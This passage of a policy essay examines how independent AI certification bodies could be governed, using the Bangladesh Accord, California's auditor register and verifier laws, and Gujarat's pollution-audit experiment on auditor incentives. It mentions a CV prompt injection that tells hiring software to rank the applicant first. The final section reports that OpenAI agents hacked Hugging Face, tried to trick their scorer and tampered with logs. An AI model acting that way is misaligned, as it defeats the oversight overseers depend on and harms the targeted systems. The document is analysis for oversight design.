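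The California Chamber of Commerce objected to SB 813 on grounds that apply to any small board. It argued that "no seven individuals" could know enough to judge technical standards in all the many fields that use AI, such as medicine, finance and transport. It contrasted the commission with established standards organisations, which draw on thousands of specialists in separate committees over many years.

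The Chamber is right that seven people cannot write all those standards, but they would not have had to. The draft already provided for working groups, and the committee's analysis suggested letting them develop individual standards and make recommendations to the full commission. The commission would then choose between options that specialists had prepared, much as a hospital's board approves a budget for surgery without knowing how to operate. The thousands of specialists are also not neutral. Companies dominate technical standards committees, as Quiniou noted, so leaving everything to such committees decides membership in favour of whoever can afford to send people.

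### Bangladesh before and after 2013

The best test of equal seats comes from the garment industry. On 23 April 2013, cracks appeared in Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka. A bank and shops on the lower floors closed, but managers of the garment factories upstairs ordered their workers back the next morning. The building collapsed that morning, killing more than 1,100 people.

Western clothing brands had relied on private auditors to check conditions at their suppliers. Such auditors had inspected at least two of the factories in Rana Plaza, but their audits did not cover whether the building was sound. The previous year, a factory in Karachi, Pakistan, had received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for decent working conditions, a few weeks before a fire there killed more than 250 people. The workers in Rana Plaza had seen the cracks but lacked the power to refuse to go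 in.

The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh followed within weeks. It was a legally binding contract between trade unions and clothing brands, eventually more than 200 of them. UNI Global Union was one of the main organisations behind it, according to the World Economic Forum's *Digital trust*. The steering committee had up to three members from the brands and three from the unions, and the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, chose the neutral chair. A party that disagreed with the committee's decision on a dispute could take the matter to binding arbitration.

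The committee left factory inspections to a chief safety inspector, who could not work for a brand, a union or a factory. It appointed the inspector but had no right to interfere with the inspector's work. Engineers checked the structure, wiring and fire protection of more than 1,600 factories. The Accord published the reports and each factory's repair plan, and brands had to stop buying from a factory that persistently refused to make the repairs.

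Workers could refuse to enter a building they reasonably believed was unsafe. They could also complain confidentially, and the Accord's staff investigated. If a factory dismissed someone for complaining, the Accord could press for reinstatement, backed by the threat of lost orders. This is much stronger protection than a board seat alone.

By the end of its first five years, the Accord reported that factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections. Progress was slower than planned, and far fewer factories had completed every repair. In 2016, the unions also used the arbitration clause to bring cases against two brands, accusing them of not doing enough to get their suppliers' factories repaired. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million. A private auditor is unlikely to sue its own client for ignoring an audit.

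These results answer some of the objections. Unions held half the committee's seats and had an obvious interest, but independent engineers judged the buildings. Arbitration could break deadlocks. Most Bangladeshi garment workers did not belong to a union, yet the inspections covered their factories too.

They do not show that equal seats caused the improvement. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up a rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, in which unions did not have an equal share of power. It covered fewer factories, and when it closed in 2018 it reported that they had completed 93% of the repairs. Both schemes had qualified engineers, public reports, buyers who could take their orders elsewhere, and intense international attention. Those features probably explain much of the progress. Equal seats may have mattered more for what the unions could do when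 a brand broke its promises.

An experiment by the economist Laura Boudreau tested joint safety committees of workers and managers, giving more precise but narrower evidence. Companies in the Alliance enforced a legal requirement for these committees in 41 factories chosen at random from 84. Compliance with the law improved and safety improved slightly, mainly in factories that were already better managed. Worker participation therefore seems to help a little by itself, and more where managers can act on what workers report.

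### How far the comparison carries to AI

Garment workers probably had a greater advantage in knowledge than office workers would have, because a cracked pillar is visible, whereas a hiring tool's bias may appear only in thousands of records. But people disagree about what makes a hiring tool fair, while engineers broadly agree on what makes a building safe. The choice of criteria therefore matters more for AI, which strengthens the case for having workers present when the board chooses them.

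The Accord's power came from a few hundred brands that bought most of what the factories made. Employers who buy AI tools could have similar power if they agreed to buy only certified ones. But they often use these tools against workers' wishes, so they have more to lose from certification than a clothing brand had from a safe staircase in a supplier's factory. Unions would therefore need some power over employers, such as a collective agreement or a law. Even a large employer may be unable to refuse an uncertified tool if the seller is one of the few companies with the most capable models.

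Unions can also lose voting power after a body is set up. In 2020, the Accord's work in Bangladesh passed to the new RMG Sustainability Council, whose board seats are split equally between brands, unions and factory owners. This cut the unions' share from half to a third, so brands and factory owners together can outvote them on any question that needs only a simple majority. A founding agreement for an AI body should therefore protect voting shares at least as carefully as the criteria, for example by requiring each side's consent to any change in the shares.

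### Advice and testimony without a vote

The EU AI Act offers a weaker form of participation. Article 67 creates an advisory forum, which gives technical advice to the European Commission and the AI Board. The Commission appoints members from industry, start-ups, small businesses, civil society and academia, and must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. The article does not list trade unions, but the Act's preamble counts "the social partners", the EU's term for employers' organisations and unions, as part of civil society. An employers' federation might therefore conceivably join as either industry or civil society.

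The forum can issue opinions and recommendations, but its members cannot block a decision, even if they all object. Its influence will depend on whether the Commission must explain why it rejects the forum's advice, which the article does not require. California's consultation duty is weaker still, since the forum is at least a standing body whose members serve two-year terms and can put their own views in writing.

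Fairwork, a research project based at the University of Oxford and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, shows what workers can contribute without seats. It scores pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation at companies that organise work through apps and websites, and has applied the method to firms whose staff label data for AI. Researchers read the company's documents, question its managers and interview workers. They award a point only if the evidence supports it, so a written appeals policy may earn nothing if workers who lost their accounts could never reach anyone.

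This approach reaches people who have no union, and it keeps their names from the company. But the researchers usually interview only a few workers at each company and do not treat them as a statistical sample, so ten interviews can show that an appeals procedure fails, but not how often. The workers also have no say over the thresholds, so they cannot decide that a wage is too low even when they can prove the company pays it.

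An independent body could use the same method for hiring software. Its assessors could interview recruiters away from their managers and ask when they last opened an application that the tool had ranked near the bottom. If most cannot remember, the employer's claim that a human makes the decision is doubtful, whatever its written procedures require.

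## Who is qualified to assess, and who approves them

Assessing a hiring tool can involve both testing the model that ranks applications and getting a recruiter to admit that she never reads the low-ranked ones. These tasks take different skills, and few people have both. The assessment also needs several other skills.

### Why one profession is not enough

An assessor of a hiring tool has to understand machine learning well enough to check that the developer tested the tool on job applications it had not seen in training, because a model does well on examples it has already learned. The assessor also needs enough statistics to tell bias from chance. If a tool shortlists 6 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women, the impact ratio is 0.67, well below the 0.8 rule of thumb, but a gap of that size often appears by chance in groups this small.

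A security specialist tries to break the tool, for instance by hiding a sentence in a CV that instructs the software to rank it first. A lawyer knows which groups the law protects, and whether marking people down for a career break may amount to discrimination against mothers. An auditor is trained to produce results that others can trust. She picks the records herself so that the company can't offer only flattering ones, keeps evidence that a second person can check, and claims no more than the evidence supports. Someone who has worked in recruitment knows that recruiters don't look past the first page of a ranking in a busy week.

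Ethics is harder to define as a competence. Ideally, the board made the difficult choices when it wrote the criteria. But the assessor still has to notice when a developer meets a criterion in a way that defeats its purpose, for example by equalising shortlisting rates by adding women at the bottom of a list that employers read from the top.

No profession teaches all of this, so assessment requires a team. Teams tend to fail where one specialist relies on another's work. The engineer may report that the tool passed its bias tests, and the lawyer may assume that those tests covered disability, when nobody had any data on it. The lead assessor therefore needs to know a little about every part of the work, mainly to ask what each specialist left out.

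### What existing credentials test

Several organisations already sell credentials to individuals. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, launched "Advanced in AI Audit" in 2025 for people who hold a recognised audit or accounting qualification. Its exam covers AI governance and risk, how AI systems operate, and audit techniques. The International Association of Privacy Professionals offers an "AI Governance Professional" certificate, which tests knowledge of AI laws, risk frameworks and the management of AI projects. This certificate would be useful to a compliance officer, but it does not test the ability to run an audit.

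Training companies such as PECB and BSI offer "lead auditor" courses for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. The courses teach people to plan and lead an audit of a company's procedures. IEEE trains assessors for its own ethics certification programme, so its credential is tied to one set of criteria.

ISACA and the privacy association both use multiple-choice exams, which a candidate could pass without ever having found a fault in a working model. The lead auditor courses are closer to the job, but they teach people to examine management systems rather than models.

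A certifier might check its assessors by planting faults in systems, and a practical exam could do the same. Suppose candidates examine ten faulty systems and must find the fault in at least six. A careful assessor who catches 70% of faults would pass 85% of the time, and a careless one who catches 30% would pass about 5% of the time. With twenty systems and a pass mark of eleven, the figures are 95% and 2%. The exam would also need some sound systems, or a candidate could pass by calling every system faulty. Building these systems and keeping them secret would be expensive, but the results would be better evidence of an assessor's ability than a certificate of attendance.

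### Registers, licences and accreditation

A state can keep a register, which is a public list of assessors and how they describe themselves. Joining usually takes only a form and a fee, so the state controls assessors mainly by striking them off. A licence is stricter, because the law bars anyone without one from doing the work, and applicants normally have to prove their competence first, as doctors do. Some states prefer designation, in which an authority names the assessors it considers expert but lets others keep working.

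A specialist body grants accreditation instead of a government department. The standard for organisations that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001 is ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, which sets separate competence requirements for the people who review applications, those who audit, and those who decide on the certificate. The people who decide cannot have done the audit, and the certifier may not sell advice on management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for what these people must know about AI and for calculating audit time.

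An accreditation body checks the certifier's files and sends its own experts to watch the certifier's staff work at a client's premises. Registers and multiple-choice exams do not include this observation. The accreditation body returns at intervals, so a certifier that dismisses its only machine-learning specialist after the first visit risks losing its accreditation.

The weakness of ISO/IEC 42006 is its narrow scope. A certifier accredited under it has shown that it can judge whether a company manages AI properly, but not that it can measure whether a hiring tool marks women down. Other standards cover product certifiers (ISO/IEC 17065) and testing laboratories (ISO/IEC 17025), but they are general and depend on there being an accepted test to apply.

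Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors and describes a "giant loophole" in a White House deal on AI. Her company sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain if governments insisted on accreditation. Her question is still a good one, and the answer differs between two Californian laws of September 2026.

### California's register of auditors

California's AB 1405 requires the Government Operations Agency to open an "AI Auditor Registry" by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The statute, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers only audits of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that an AI system needs to comply with Californian law. It would not cover a bias audit under New York City's law or a test that an employer commissions for its own information. *These three states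 laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supported the law, describes the requirement more broadly as a ban on any unregistered AI audit.

To register, an auditor supplies its name and contact details, the Californian laws under which it works, any accreditations it holds and a description of up to 500 words. It also files a standard operating procedure that lists the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or reliable. The agency publishes all of this, though the auditor can black out trade secrets. Like a licensing law, AB 1405 bars unregistered auditors from doing the work, but it requires no exam or minimum qualification to register.

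The law requires auditors to be competent, but they do not have to prove it before they start auditing. The people assigned to an audit must "collectively possess" the necessary knowledge and skills, including any specialised expertise, so the law treats an audit as work for a team. The first outsider to check the team's competence may be an official investigating a complaint.

Several rules protect auditors' independence. An auditor may not examine work that it materially designed or operated for the client, or take on a client in which it has an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Nobody may work on an audit if, in the previous twelve months, they held a job with the client that gave them material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Nobody working on the audit may seek or negotiate a job with the client during the audit.

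The 2025 version of the job rule, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) summarises, barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit. The enacted version lets an auditor ask the client for a job within days of signing a favourable report. The 2025 text also prohibited auditors from knowingly making material misrepresentations in their reports and restricted what they could disclose about clients. The enacted text has neither clause, though contracts and the general law on fraud presumably impose many of the same restrictions.

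The auditor's report goes to the client. It must set out the scope, the results, possible remedies for each deficiency, and the audit's limitations, including any gaps in the auditor's access. Disclosing these gaps helps a reader see when a clean result means only that the company withheld its records. But the statute does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state. The auditor must keep its evidence for ten years.

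Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct on the agency's website. The law allows reports from "natural persons", so a trade union could not file one in its own name, though one of its officials could. An auditor may not stop its staff from reporting it or punish them for doing so. The agency may investigate but does not have to. If it finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General, after giving the auditor notice and a chance to correct or contest the violation.

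### The exception for accountants

Licensed accountants and their firms must register like everyone else, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on reports and independence if they follow their profession's standards. If the agency determines that an accountant has violated the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. This order is odd because the agency apparently has to reach a conclusion before the investigation begins.

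The exception addresses a complaint about the earlier version of the bill. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the Board of Accountancy had warned the bill could create overlapping oversight of the same people and make audits inconsistent and more expensive. It is also reasonable to trust accountants to be independent, since they already face discipline and can lose their licence.

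Accountancy firms have a weaker claim to expertise in machine learning. The exception that frees them from the independence rules also frees them from the requirement that a team have the right expertise, because both are in the same list. Their competence to audit an AI system therefore rests on their profession's general rule that members should take on only work they can do. That rule lets a firm bring in specialists, and a large firm probably would, but a small practice that has never examined a model might not realise how much expertise it lacks.

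The definition of a covered audit also suits accountants. In an audit of internal controls, the auditor checks whether the company has a procedure for testing each release for bias and whether staff follow it, but does not necessarily measure the bias. Accountants already do similar work on financial controls.

The Senate Committee on Appropriations reported an official estimate that the 2025 version would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year for the website, staff, complaints and enforcement. The law caps registration fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 100 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the whole estimated cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. This would be a small expense for a global accountancy firm but could exclude a university laboratory or a three-person company specialising in bias testing. The state could charge less and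 cover the rest from taxes.

### California's designated verifiers

SB 813, the law on independent verification organizations (IVOs), adds a more selective tier above the register. By 1 January 2028, the same agency must write criteria for designating IVOs, a task that an earlier draft gave to a commission. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they intend to use, and supply documents so the agency can verify this information.

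The statute, as CalMatters reproduces it, requires the agency to consider at least four things: whether the organisation can assess the risks of an AI system and identify suitable measures, whether it has staff with "sufficient technical expertise", whether it manages conflicts of interest, and whether it is independent of the company it assesses. The law leaves the agency to define "sufficient", and its effect depends largely on that definition. The agency could accept a list of CVs or set a practical exam with planted faults.

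The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must consider failures to follow standards, false statements in applications or reports, conflicts of interest, poor records, conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence, and lapses in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity matters because an assessor with deep access to several developers' models would be an attractive target for thieves.

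Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. The enacted text sets no expiry date for designations, so an IVO keeps its status until it is revoked. Under an early version of the bill, each designation would have expired after three years unless the state renewed it.

Designation gives an organisation a title but no work reserved for it, since the law does not require anyone to hire an IVO. Its value will depend on whether buyers, insurers and courts treat designated assessors as better than others.

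### Virginia and the federal draft

The February version of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026) would have required verifiers to hold a state licence. The enacted version, *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science*, only directs a legislative commission to evaluate whether a framework for IVOs is feasible. The commission has to consider licensing only if it recommends such a framework. The Transparency Coalition expected legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027, which seems optimistic given how little the Act commits them to.

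The commission received $25,000 for the work and had to report by 1 November 2026. It does not seem to have published a report yet.

The strictest proposal is a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in draft in June 2026. According to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis of SB 813, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, review the results of their audits, and suspend or revoke licences. Large developers of the most capable models would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted records. A licence would therefore be valuable, because the law would guarantee demand for licensed IVOs.

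The text was a "discussion draft", which members of Congress circulate for comment before introducing a bill. In late October, the Transparency Coalition still described federal requirements as something for the future.

| Scheme | Status in late 2026 | Check before an assessor starts | Work closed to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's register (AB 1405) | Law, with the register due by January 2029 | Published information, but no test | Audits of controls needed to comply with state law |
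| California's IVOs (SB 813) | Law, with criteria due by January 2028 | The agency judges an application | None |
| Virginia (HB 797) | Feasibility study | Undecided | Undecided |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June | Federal licence | Compulsory audits of large frontier developers |
| Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 | Published standard | An accreditation body examines the certifier and watches it work | None, unless a law or a buyer requires accreditation |

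A firm that works across the United States may eventually need several approvals. TechNet, a technology industry group, pointed out that Ohio was considering an IVO bill and Connecticut a pilot programme, each based on different assumptions. SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable and to accept audits that firms prepared for similar requirements. International accreditation handles this better because it is meant to let one country rely on another's certifiers.

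### Whether it is too early

Business groups opposed AB 1405 mainly because of its timing. In 2025, a coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce said the bill was premature because comprehensive standards, qualified auditors and clear oversight did not exist. The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, described AI auditing as "nascent" and short of standards, rules of professional conduct and resources. According to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public hearings, a witness for the Chamber warned that a registry without clear standards would lead to questionable audits and "breed distrust".

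The same argument arose in Illinois over its law requiring audits of the largest developers. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) wrote in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes "a profession that does not exist". NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* replied that the audits do not begin until 2028, which leaves time to prepare.

Supporters of AB 1405 agreed that the field was immature but saw this as a reason to pass the bill. TechEquity Action, a campaign group, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI auditing "needs structure and standards to grow". Oakland Privacy, another campaign group, expected new demand to attract new auditors anyway and thought the state could help businesses find them. On this view, standards develop once identifiable people are doing the work, publishing their methods and answering for their mistakes. Waiting for standards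 first could mean waiting indefinitely, because nobody would have the experience to write them.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in 2025 that the bill "neither mandates audits nor prescribes how" auditors should conduct them, although part of the business coalition's case described a mandatory auditing regime. The coalition's fear was understandable, since other bills before the legislature did require audits, and a ready list of auditors would make those bills easier to pass.

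The warning about false credibility is stronger, and the law's final wording increases the risk. Auditors must display their registration number on every advertisement for covered audits. The state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement, but only on its own website. An employer who sees "Registered AI Auditor No. 214" in an advertisement will probably assume that somebody tested the firm's competence.

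The history of accountancy partly supports approving practitioners before detailed standards exist. New York began certifying public accountants in 1896, more than forty years before a national committee of American accountants started to issue common accounting rules. But New York examined its accountants, while California will only list its AI auditors, and company accounts were not reliably honest in the decades between 1896 and the 1930s. Malta's more recent experience is less encouraging, since there is little public sign that a profession grew up around its approved auditors.

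A sensible compromise is to let assessors start before standards are well developed, but require them to disclose more of their work until then. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, recommended that auditors without agreed standards disclose their methods so that others can evaluate them, and suggested that a certification process for auditors might be needed. AB 1405 partly follows this advice through its published operating procedures. It also requires auditors to follow recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which amounts to a concession to opponents about the state of the field.

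The legislature also postponed the register from 2027 to 2029, which gives the agency time to introduce a practical exam. It could probably do so without a new statute, because the law lets it adopt further professional standards, including standards of competence. But licensed accountants would automatically satisfy those standards, so the people most likely to dominate the market would apparently not have to take the exam.

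## Who pays and who chooses the assessor

Most AI assessors work for a company that chose them, pays them and will decide next year whether to hire them again. An exam with planted faults can show whether an assessor is able to find a fault, but not whether she will report it to such a company. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (2026) grades auditors partly by who controls them. It puts most third-party audits of algorithms below the top grade because the audited company pays for them. The top grade is for auditors whom someone other than the audited company appoints and pays, and who have enforceable rights of access.

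### When a lenient report pays

Let *V* be the value of the repeat business that an assessor gains by being lenient, *p* the chance that somebody discovers the leniency, and *L* what the assessor would then lose. Leniency pays when

*V* > *p* × *L*

Suppose, with invented figures, that the business is worth 300,000 to the assessor and that discovery would cost it 2,000,000 in lost clients, fines and legal claims. Leniency is then profitable only if the chance of discovery is below 15%. At 5%, the expected loss is 100,000, and at 20% it is 400,000.

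*V* is smaller than the client's total value, because some clients stay after a bad report. If a client is worth 1,000,000 and has a 90% chance of staying after a lenient report and a 60% chance after an honest one, leniency gains the assessor an expected 300,000. But *V* also includes anything else the client might offer, such as consulting work or a job, which California's AB 1405 allows an auditor to seek soon after the audit. If leniency added 500,000 in expected consulting fees, the break-even chance of discovery would rise from 15% to 40%.

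Wanting to keep a client can sway even an honest assessor, because many findings are borderline and the assessor can sincerely decide that such a result is a pass.

A body that wants honest reports can reduce *V*, raise *p* or raise *L*. Researchers in India tried all three at once.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for factories with high pollution potential. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions in three seasons and reported to the state's pollution regulator.

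The scheme already had safeguards that reformers often ask for. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

These rules did not produce honest reports. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that 29% of audits under the ordinary system falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. According to a summary of the research by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% did. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost around 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

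The researchers and the regulator tested a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the readings.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
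- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

In the inequality, assigning auditors and paying them centrally reduces *V*, because a lenient report no longer wins the auditor the next contract. Repeat visits, which the study calls backchecks, raise *p*. The chance of facing at least one backcheck also grows with the number of factories where an auditor distorts the results, reaching 67% at five factories if each has an independent one-in-five chance. The accuracy payments raise *L*.

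Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the factories with the new rules. This is the most useful result for designing an AI certification body, because it suggests that the old system's problem lay more in its incentives than in its choice of auditors.

The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), which the summary gives as a 28% reduction. This result is less secure than the one on honesty because a few very dirty factories account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The improvement was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from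 chance.

Honest reports changed behaviour where the regulator acted on them. The dirtiest factories cleaned up most, apparently because they had most to fear. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The researchers tested the reforms together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped. The reforms also depend on each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, they could look for a lenient one even under central payment. Without backchecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and do no more work than before.

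The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300. Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015. But the experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that backcheckers might eventually collude with auditors.

### What would work for AI

Random assignment should be easy to apply to hiring tools. Several firms can calculate the selection rates of men and women, and the body could choose one at random from those with the right expertise and no conflict of interest. An assessor might still be assigned to the same developer again, but its earlier report would not affect the chance of that.

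Random assignment is harder for the most capable models, because few teams can examine them and each needs time to learn how the developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor has to learn a client's books, and the same reasoning applies here. The body would also have to restrict other business between an assessor and the developer it audits. An assessor assigned at random still has a reason to be lenient if it hopes to sell the developer a security test later.

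A single flat fee would suit AI badly. The factories in the experiment were mostly textile plants with fairly similar audit costs, but a tool that sorts CVs by keyword takes far less work to assess than one built on a large language model. The body could set several fee bands. In an invented example, 200 vendors of hiring tools each need an assessment costing 50,000 on average. The assessments cost 10 million in total, and repeating a fifth of them adds 2 million. If the vendors have combined software sales of 2 billion, a levy of 0.6% on sales covers everything, and a small vendor with sales of 500,000 pays 3,000.

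Backchecks need a measurement that two honest people would make in the same way. A hiring tool's selection rates qualify, provided the developer keeps the version that the first assessor tested. Backchecks don't work for judgements about whether a company's safeguards against misuse are adequate, because two careful assessors might disagree, and a bonus for matching the backchecker would reward guessing the backchecker's answer.

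Planted faults avoid this problem, because whoever plants a fault knows the right answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar idea from economic theory, in which the person paying for monitoring secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. An AI body could do this more cheaply than a pollution regulator, which can't reasonably put dye in a river to test a monitor.

The penalties may be the hardest part to copy. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, whereas a voluntary certifier can only refuse a certificate that the developer was not required to seek. Accurate reports might therefore change little unless buyers or regulators respond to them.

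### Audits in other industries

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared 13 kinds of audit, mostly American, from organic food to nursing homes. They classed ten as third-party audits. In six of these, including audits of company accounts and of children's products, the audited company chooses and pays a private auditor. In the other four, a regulator chooses the auditors, who are public officials. No regulator selects and pays private auditors in any of the ten, so Gujarat's model has little precedent among them.

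All six schemes in which the company chooses its auditor require accreditation, but only two require auditors to rotate. Raji and colleagues conclude that an audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a company's check on itself if the company picks and pays the auditor, controls the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and faces few consequences. Scope and access matter as much as money, because even an auditor who doesn't need the fee cannot report on records she never saw.

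Two early audits of hiring software show how the company being audited can shape the audit. Pymetrics helped frame the questions its auditors would ask, in what they called a "cooperative audit". HireVue controlled the scope of its audit and the public communication about it, and anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The auditors may have done careful work within those limits, but a rejected applicant could not know what the audits had left out.

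The evidence that Raji and colleagues collect from other fields mostly fits the inequality. Car owners tend not to return to emissions-testing stations that fail them, and stations with more opportunities to sell other services are more likely to pass cars that should fail. Pay consultants who also sold a company other services recommended higher salaries for its chief executive. But one study of expert reports in company takeovers found that the hope of selling other services did not reduce the quality of the reports.

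Familiarity can also affect judgement. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, monitors were more lenient with places they had inspected before. But studies of compulsory rotation have had mixed results, since a new auditor knows less about the company. For a complicated AI developer, replacing the whole team each year would probably do more harm than good. The body could instead change the lead assessor and keep some of the specialists.

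Defenders of client-paid audits can reply that an auditor's reputation is worth more than any one client. Brundage and colleagues include reputation in their case for independent auditors, and Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy charged more even in Gujarat. Reputation raises *L*, but this has little effect if *p* is close to zero. Reputation can also fail as a safeguard when *L* is large. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accountancy firms, earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron, whose accounts overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. A partner who depends on one large client may lose more from upsetting it than from a scandal whose losses the whole firm shares.

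### Fees, pools and a clearinghouse

Under California's SB 813, the company hires its own assessor. According to the statute as reproduced by GovBuddy, IVOs may accept payment at "reasonable market rates" from the company they assess, but may not agree to terms that make the payment or its amount depend on the result. This clause is one of the criteria for designating an IVO.

This rules out the crudest arrangement, a bonus for a clean report, but it doesn't affect *V*, because the company can pay this year's fee in full and hire a more lenient assessor next year. The reference to market rates may not be much of a safeguard either. In Gujarat, the market rate was too low to pay for a proper audit because many of the buyers did not want one.

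Disclosure would help a little. A reader who learns that an assessor earns half its income from one client can give its reports less weight, but can't tell how much less. Brundage and colleagues recommend public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services and disclosure of financial ties, and suggest that publishing the terms of client-paid audits may improve quality. According to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis of SB 813, Illinois requires the auditors of its largest AI developers to report how they manage conflicts of interest and any conflicts among the people who worked on the audit.

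Anthropic (2026), which develops some of the most capable models, goes further in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals mainly for the US federal government. It recommends government or pooled funding, so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer. It also suggests that public agencies could prevent "evaluator shopping" by rating evaluators and assigning highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

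That is close to the Gujarat system, and it is notable for a company to propose giving up the choice of its own examiner. But random assignment is only something that agencies "could" do. The framework's basic rule is that each developer must engage at least one qualified evaluator, which leaves the choice with the developer. Anthropic also suggests that ratings reward the rigour of an evaluator's public reasoning. Such ratings may mislead, because an evaluator can argue well from incomplete evidence, so they should also depend on how many planted faults the evaluator finds. The proposals cover only very large developers and four catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, so a vendor of hiring software would fall outside them.

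*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes the third design. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and choose the auditor for each company. Developers would still provide the money, but auditors would not depend on the developers they examined for their contracts.

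The clearinghouse's weak point is that participation is voluntary. If ten developers pay equal fees and two threaten to leave over a harsh report, it could lose a fifth of its income. It would then face the pressure it was meant to lift from individual auditors. A compulsory levy would prevent this. A rule that only companies in the scheme may sell to government might also work, by persuading most large developers to stay.

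| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | Remaining reason for leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | The assessed company, whatever the result | The company | Next year's contract |
| Anthropic's framework | Possibly a government or an industry pool | The developer, or a random draw in some cases | Next year's contract, where there is no draw |
| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | Companies that opt in | The clearinghouse | Companies can leave the scheme |
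| Gujarat experiment | A central pool, at a fixed rate | A random draw | Bribes and other business |

An independent body for hiring tools should start with the levy and the random draw, because assessors for these tools are easier to find and the tests are easier to repeat. A body for frontier models may at first have to give the developer some choice of assessor. It could require the developer to pick from a list and keep the same assessor for several years, so that the developer cannot dismiss an assessor over one bad report.

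### Free credits from the company under investigation

Assessors may depend on a company even when it pays them no fee. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI coordinated a several-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from the research group Redwood Research then investigated the agents' behaviour. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the investigators used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to run its models.

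The terms gave OpenAI influence in other ways. The investigators worked on its premises for six days in total, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts the opening of their report. OpenAI could redact the report, though the investigators state that it redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Greenblatt (2026), in a post of the same title, adds that OpenAI defined the period in scope, 7 to 13 July.

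None of this seems to have made the report lenient. The investigators wrote that the agents had tried to trick the system that scored their work and had even tried to tamper with logs. They also disclosed the conditions, so outsiders can discuss them. Still, an organisation that needs free credits and a desk at the company for its next investigation has something to lose by offending the company, and assessors who work inside AI companies for months may have more to lose. For such an organisation, *V* consists of future access rather than fees.

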